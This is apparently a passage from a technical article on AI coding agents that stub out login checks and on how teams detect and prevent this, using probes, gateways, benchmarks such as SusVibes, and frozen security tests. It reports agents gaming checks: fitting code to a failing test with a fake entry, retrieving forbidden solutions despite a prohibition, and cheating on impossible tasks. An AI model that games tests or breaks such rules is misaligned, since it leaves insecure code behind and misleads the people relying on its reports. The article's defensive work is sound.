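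BACScan also shows why a status code can mislead. In one shop application, a user who tried to delete someone else's order got the same redirect as the owner, although the service had refused the deletion. In an auction application, the attacker changed the victim's username, but the response contained only the attacker's own details. BACScan therefore then loads another page to see whether the data changed. The invoice team can do the same in a test environment by creating a disposable invoice, sending the probes and checking whether the invoice still exists.

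Dharmaadi and colleagues say that ZAP and Burp Suite, two popular scanners, need a person to list which users may call which functions. Writing that list is a lot of work for someone testing unfamiliar applications, but the invoice team already knows what belongs on it. With the list, a scanner doesn't have to infer which routes are public.

### Staging, canary releases and scheduled checks

Testers can run the probes in staging first, where it is safe to delete invoices. But staging often has its own settings and may have the test-mode flag on, so a pass there doesn't show that production is safe.

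Many companies release a new version first as a canary, which handles a small share of real traffic while the old version handles the rest. The probes have to reach the canary, but if it gets 1% of requests at random, six probes sent to the normal address will all miss it 94% of the time (0.99⁶ ≈ 0.94). The team should give the canary a separate internal address or set up another way to send the probes to it. If a probe fails, the release tool can send all traffic back to the old version.

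A drop in refused requests on a canary can reveal an authentication stub. If 2% of requests normally get a 401 because a token has expired, a canary that has handled 1,000 requests should have refused about 20. Refusing none would be a strong sign that authentication is disabled. The usual canary alarms, such as those for a rise in errors, would miss the stub because it tends to make errors rarer. A drop in refusals wouldn't reveal a hardcoded token, since the real check still handles all other requests.

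Someone can also change a production setting without releasing a new version, so the probes should keep running on a schedule. If they run every ten minutes, the team will learn of a change that opens the service within about ten minutes. These checks are harmless because they target an invoice that doesn't exist. The probe accounts are still a risk, because an attacker who steals the administrator's password can delete real invoices. The team could run the administrator probe only in staging. In production, it could test a genuine login with a route that reads a dummy invoice.

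### A gateway in front of the service

An API gateway is a server that receives requests before the application does. *Securing Vibe-Coded APIs* (Totten, 2026) recommends that the gateway verify every caller's key or token, so that strangers can't get in even if the application has no login check. Totten writes for Zuplo, which sells gateways, but the argument is sound for requests that go through one. If a stranger sent a request to delete invoice 42, the gateway would return a 401 and the mock user function would never run.

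The gateway leaves the bypass in the application. A viewer with a valid token passes the gateway, and the mock user function then treats them as an administrator. The gateway rejects a request that has the `X-Test-Mode` header but no token, but unless it removes that header, a viewer can add it to a normal request and become an administrator. The tester should therefore resend each header from the test files with a viewer's token and expect a 403.

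The gateway can also hide the bypass from the tester, because it returns the correct 401 to a probe without a credential before the request reaches the service. To find out whether the service itself authenticates requests, the team also has to send the probes directly to it from inside the company's network.

The gateway needs a complete list of routes too. Totten suggests asking the AI coding tool to write the OpenAPI file for the gateway, but an agent that left a route unprotected may also omit it from the file. An omitted route is unreachable from outside if the gateway forwards only listed routes, but it can be reached without a token if the gateway forwards everything and checks tokens only on listed routes.

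Some services don't check tokens and rely on the gateway to do it. After verifying the token, the gateway adds a header such as `X-User-Role: admin`, which the service accepts. An outsider can send the same header, so the gateway must delete any copy that arrives with a request. Anyone who can reach the service without going through the gateway can also forge the header. To prevent this, the service can verify the original token again, or the company can block all connections to the service except those from the gateway.

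## Can agents be instructed or trained not to write the bypass?

Code scans, build rules and probes find a bypass after an agent has written it. To try to prevent one, a team can change the agent's instructions or tests, and the model's developer can change its training. Changes to instructions, tests and training have each helped in experiments, but none made agents' code reliably secure, and the experiments didn't count login stubs separately.

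### Feature requests that don't mention security

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested instructions on features that human programmers had once got wrong. The current version of their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks from 100 open-source Python projects. The original solutions change about 175 lines on average.

Each task starts from a commit that fixed a known vulnerability and also changed the project's tests. The researchers built the task in four steps:

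1. They went back to the version just before the fix, which contained both the feature and the flaw.
2. A coding agent deleted the feature's code, including the flawed part.
3. A second agent wrote a request for the missing feature, in the style of an ordinary bug report, without mentioning security.
4. A third agent compared the request with the fixed code. If the fixed code did anything the request didn't call for, the process went back to step 2 and deleted a larger piece.

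The project had the functional tests before the fix, and its maintainers added the security tests with the fix. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the vulnerable version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, while the fixed version passed both. Five software engineers then looked for security tests that would reject a secure solution merely because it differed from the original fix. They rewrote many of these tests, and 14 of the 200 tasks were dropped.

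In one task, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to write part of aiohttp-session, a library that keeps a website's users logged in. Sessions should expire after a set time. The model's code stored the time limit and read the session's creation time but never compared the two, so a stolen session cookie would work indefinitely. The code passed the functional tests. An invoice service that ignored its tokens' expiry times would have the same problem.

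The researchers tested four models (Claude Sonnet 4, Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) in three kinds of agent software. Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent had the highest rate of working solutions, at 57.0% of attempts, but only 11.8% of its attempts were both working and secure, so about four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable. No combination of model and agent software produced working and secure code in more than 12.9% of attempts.

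Changes across several files were especially hard. Sonnet 4 solved 20 of the 130 single-file tasks securely, but only 1 of the 33 tasks that needed changes to more than two files. Login code is often spread across several files, such as the middleware, the settings and the start-up file.

### What security prompts changed

All those runs already included a reminder to follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. Zhao and colleagues then tried two stronger prompts with Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent. In the first, the agent chose the relevant weaknesses from a list of CWE entries before writing code. The second, the "oracle" prompt, named the weakness that the hidden tests would check for. The task counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

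| Prompt | Working solutions | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 106 of 186 (57.0%) | 22 of 186 (11.8%) |
| Agent chooses the weaknesses | 93 of 186 (50.0%) | 27 of 186 (14.5%) |
| Prompt names the weakness | 103 of 186 (55.4%) | 28 of 186 (15.1%) |

Even naming the weakness produced only six additional secure solutions. In the paper's first version, which had 200 tasks, the stronger prompts slightly reduced the number of solutions that both worked and were secure, so the effect is small enough that revising the benchmark reversed it.

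When the agent chose the weaknesses itself, it picked about seven per task and still often missed the right one. Some of its insecure solutions became secure, but some secure ones stopped working. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the agent concentrated on security and neglected the feature.

SusVibes had no run without the general reminder, so it can't show what the reminder achieved. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) compared prompts with and without a request for security on 48 much smaller tasks, each asking for a single function. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 did each task five times with each of two prompts. One prompt asked it to check that the code worked, and the other asked for code that was both working and secure. The security prompt raised the share of secure programs from 87.1% to 91.2% but lowered the share that worked from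 94.2% to 88.8%. The share that were both rose from 86.7% to 87.9%, which is three more programs out of 240.

Short reminders have done better elsewhere. In Deng and colleagues' replays of past mistakes, asking for production-ready code cut the rate of repeated flaws by more than half. The effect of a reminder evidently depends on the task and the model.

Forbidding a shortcut doesn't reliably prevent it either. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AuraForge*, examined 5,174 SusVibes runs in which the prompt prohibited agents from looking up the original solution. The solution was still available, mostly in the project's commit history, and agents retrieved it in 16% of runs. One model retrieved it in 40% of its runs. The study had no comparison runs without the prohibition, so the prohibition may have deterred some agents. But a rule such as "never stub the login" could fail in the same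 way if stubbing it remains the easiest way to finish.

Stating exactly what the service must do is probably better than naming a weakness to avoid. An agent can build and test "Return 401 for a token signed with the wrong key", but it has to work out what "avoid CWE-287" means for the service. In Ong and Vikati's experiment, agents did much better on tests of the security requirements in their prompts than on tests of protections that weren't in the prompts. The two sets of tests covered different things, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

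### Newer models on the same tasks

Wang and colleagues ran the tasks from the original SusVibes study on two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, and blocked commands that could download the original solutions.

Endor Labs, which sells security software for coding agents, also tests new models on SusVibes tasks. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports the company's best result, which is for Claude Fable 5.1. *OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol* (Compagna, 2026) reports its result for Sol in OpenAI's own agent software.

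| Model and agent software | Reported by | Working | Working and secure | Share of working solutions that are secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent | Zhao and colleagues | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, mini-swe-agent | Wang and colleagues | 79.6% | 15.6% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mini-swe-agent | Wang and colleagues | 84.4% | 21.5% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | Compagna | 70.9% | 23.5% | 33% |
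| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | Compagna | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | Compagna | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

Newer models are clearly better at these tasks, but even with Fable 5.1, more than half of the working solutions failed the security tests. The results don't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Endor Labs leaves out tasks whose security tests it considers too strict, which raises the scores, and it doesn't count solutions that a model seems to have remembered from its training data. Excluding those solutions lowered Opus 5's secure score from 46.4% to 32.4%, but Fable 5.1's only from 41.3% to 37.4%. The company has an interest in showing that agents need security tools, though its top scores are higher than the academic researchers'.

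A model that writes more working code doesn't necessarily write more secure code. In Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each wrote working code in 84.9% of tasks in the code editor Cursor. GPT-5.5's code was also secure in 24.0% of tasks, and Opus 4.6's in 11.2%.

### Making the shortcut fail the tests

A team can prompt the agent to do more than the tests require, or add negative tests so that a stub no longer passes. The table shows roughly the least code an agent has to write in `get_current_user` to pass as the invoice team improves its tests.

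| What the tests send | Least code that passes |
|---|---|
| A saved administrator's token, which should work | Return an administrator for every request |
| Also a saved viewer's token, which should get a 403 | Read the role from the token without checking the signature |
| Also one saved forged token, which should get a 401 | The same, plus a line that rejects that token |
| New tokens on every run, some of them signed with the wrong key | Check the signature |
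| Also a correctly signed token that has expired | Check the signature and the expiry time |

By the last row, the real check is shorter than any cheat because a single call to `jwt.decode` verifies both the signature and the expiry time.

The tokens have to be new each time because an agent that can read the tests can copy any fixed string into the service. If the genuine and forged tokens differ only in the key that signed them, the service has to use the key to tell them apart. An agent could still add a hardcoded token as a second way in, but no test sends one, so it wouldn't help the agent pass.

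The team should write these tests before the agent starts and prevent it from editing them. Hiding the tests is safer still, but in the experiments with impossible tasks, it made agents worse at ordinary ones. Tests with fresh tokens contain little that an agent could copy, so letting the agent read but not edit them may be a reasonable compromise.

OWASP warns that tests an agent writes for its own code provide no independent assurance. If an agent stubs the login and then writes the tests, it will probably test that the stub works.

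### Tests written before any code exists

SecGent, which Al Mamun and Uddin built, applies a version of this idea. It has a model write the tests first, then "freezes" them so that they can't be changed to suit the code.

Given a programming task, SecGent searches 944 CWE entries for the five most relevant weaknesses. A testing agent reads the task and those entries, then writes one functional test and one security test. A separate coding agent then writes the program with the same CWE entries but without seeing the tests. If the program fails, the coding agent gets a report of the failure and up to two repair attempts. SecGent keeps a repair only if it passes a test that the previous version failed and still passes every test that the previous version passed.

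The researchers then checked the finished programs with separate tests from CWEval, a benchmark of 119 short tasks in five programming languages. For Sonnet 5.5, the share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 81.2% with a plain prompt to 92.1% with SecGent. For four smaller open models, the average rose from about 52% to 71.6%.

SecGent achieved most of that gain without test feedback. With Sonnet 5.5, it reached 89.4% without feedback, and feedback added only 2.7 points. For the open models, feedback added about two points on average. The CWE entries and the prompt seem to account for most of the rest of the gain. Security guidance helped more here than SusVibes found, perhaps because a single function is easier to secure than a feature in a large project.

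The tests also led to more fixes for ordinary bugs than for security flaws. Across all five models, repairs made 71 programs both working and secure, and 66 of those hadn't worked before. Another 11 programs were both working and secure until a repair broke them.

In one of those 11 cases, the program correctly returned a directory listing, but the frozen test wrongly required the list to include the directory's own name. After seeing the failure, the coding agent wrote code that added a fake entry with that name, and SecGent kept the "repair" because the test now passed. The agent could fit the code to the test even though the test was hidden, because the failure report revealed the expected result. Similarly, if a login test wrongly requires an expired token to work, the agent may remove the expiry check.

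Al Mamun and Uddin say that "a pass establishes only those tested properties". Passing a forged-token test, for example, doesn't show that `X-Test-Mode` is gone or that the invoice export requires a login. The study didn't compare frozen tests with tests written after the code, so it doesn't show how much freezing the tests helped.

### Training on security tests

Adding security tests to training tasks should stop training from rewarding code that works but is insecure. However, few projects have enough good security tests. Wang and colleagues built AuraForge to write these tests automatically from public records of past vulnerabilities.

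One agent reads the public record, such as the CVE entry and the advisories it links to, but can't see the project's code. It writes down what an attacker could do, which inputs the attacker controls and what must never happen, and deliberately leaves out possible defences. A second agent works with the vulnerable code and turns each form of attack into a test. For a login flaw, the test might check that a stranger can't read the protected data. It wouldn't require a particular error message, because a secure service could either refuse the request or redirect the stranger to the login page.

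AuraForge then runs the tests on the code before and after the historical fix. It accepts a set of tests only if both runs finish without errors and at least one test fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the fixed one.

Both results are needed. A test that passes on the vulnerable version, such as one that sends `"invalid-token"` to a service with a hardcoded token, can't detect the flaw. A test that fails on the fixed version may be broken or may require something unrelated to the flaw. A team can check its own tests similarly with mutation testing.

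The rule compares only one vulnerable version with one fixed version, so a test that requires the exact wording of the original error message could also pass it. Wang and colleagues therefore ran the tests on 2,450 other working solutions written by agents. AuraForge's tests rejected 98.6% of the vulnerable solutions, and the maintainers' tests rejected 98.3%. AuraForge's tests wrongly rejected 2.8% of the secure solutions, compared with 16.7% for the maintainers' tests.

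The detection rates are probably somewhat too high. When both sets of tests gave the same result for a solution, the researchers assumed that result was correct, so the rates don't account for flaws that both sets missed. In 14 of the 25 known cases where AuraForge's tests missed a flaw, the test never observed the vulnerable behaviour, mostly because it had replaced part of the program with a mock. Scope3's authentication tests failed to catch the problem for the same reason.

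DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash attempted the resulting 679 tasks. The researchers kept 594 attempts that passed both kinds of test and used them as training examples for Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model. The prompts for 108 of these attempts had included a hint about the vulnerability. The researchers removed the hint before training so that the smaller model would learn to write secure code without one.

| Tasks | Result | Before training | After training |
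|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, 186 Python tasks | Working | 12.9% | 28.0% |
| SusVibes, 186 Python tasks | Working and secure | 2.1% | 5.9% |
| 82 new JavaScript and TypeScript tasks | Working | 12.2% | 36.6% |
| 82 new JavaScript and TypeScript tasks | Working and secure | 0% | 8.5% |

On the Python tasks, the number of solutions that were both working and secure rose from 4 to 11. Much of that improvement came from learning to write code that works, since the number of working solutions rose from 24 to 52, while the share of them that were secure rose only from about 17% to 21%.

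Wang and colleagues also trained a version on attempts selected with the maintainers' tests, and it produced 9 secure Python solutions instead of 11. That version had fewer tasks to learn from, which could explain the difference. They didn't train one on attempts selected with functional tests alone, so it's hard to say how much the security tests contributed.

The model learned by imitating good solutions. Using these tests as rewards in reinforcement learning is still future work, and it would give a model an incentive to cheat on the security tests too. AuraForge partly protects against this by adding the security tests only after the agent has finished, running them in a fresh environment and discarding any changes the agent made to files the tests use.

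Changes to a large model can make a much bigger difference. Fable 5.0 had a secure score of 19.6% on the SusVibes tasks, and Fable 5.1 scored nearly twice that. The scores don't show what Anthropic changed, so they are weak evidence for any particular training method.

### When the login server is out of reach

Better prompts and training won't help an agent connect to a login server that its sandbox blocks. The team can give it a substitute that issues test tokens while the service keeps its real check. The substitute could be a local identity provider, which is a small login server running inside the sandbox. Keycloak, an open-source login server, can run this way. For the invoice service, a few lines in a test file are enough:

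```python
KEY = rsa.generate_private_key(public_exponent=65537, key_size=2048)

def make_token(role, key=KEY, expires_in=300):
    claims = {"sub": "1", "role": role, "exp": int(time.time()) + expires_in}
    return jwt.encode(claims, key, algorithm="RS256")
```

During the tests, the service loads the public half of `KEY` instead of the production key. `make_token("admin")` then gives the agent a valid administrator token. Signing with a different key produces a forged token, and `expires_in=-60` produces an expired one. The agent no longer has a reason to replace `get_current_user`, because the real function works in the sandbox.

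The program creates a new key each time, so the repository contains no signing key for a stranger to copy. The service shouldn't have a default address or key for its identity provider, because a production server with a missing setting might then trust the test provider.

Some logins are too complicated to imitate, and for these the agent may need an account on a shared test server. OWASP recommends temporary credentials that cover only the current task, and says that agents shouldn't have access to production credentials. This is expert advice with no measurements to support it. A local identity provider should remove the obstacle that makes a stub attractive, but the studies of agents' code described here didn't test whether agents then write fewer stubs.

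If the team can't supply a substitute, the agent needs an acceptable way to stop. Its instructions could say: "If you can't reach the login server, leave the login check unchanged, stop and report what you need." The software that runs the agent must then accept "blocked" as a result and pass the report to a person. In an experiment on impossible tasks, none of which involved building a login, permission to stop sharply reduced cheating by GPT-5 and o3 but hardly affected Claude Opus 4.1.

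Sometimes the work has to continue without a login. In that case, the agent should declare the stub with a fixed label and make it fail closed, which means that it refuses every request:

```python
def get_current_user(request):
    # AUTH-STUB: login server not available in the sandbox
    raise Unauthorized()
```

The tests for deleting invoices can still replace this function with a fake administrator in the test file. If the stub reaches production by mistake, every employee gets a 401 and somebody complains within minutes. That outage is much safer than having a fake administrator in production.

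CI can block a release that contains `AUTH-STUB`, much as it can with the `TESTONLY_` prefix. An agent may forget the label, but a stub that refuses everyone is safe without it. Declared stubs that fail closed are sensible engineering advice, as is the local identity provider, but none of the studies described here tested either. A team could test the stubs by switching off the login server, giving an agent the same login task several times with and without the instruction to write them, and counting how many of the services let in someone without valid credentials.
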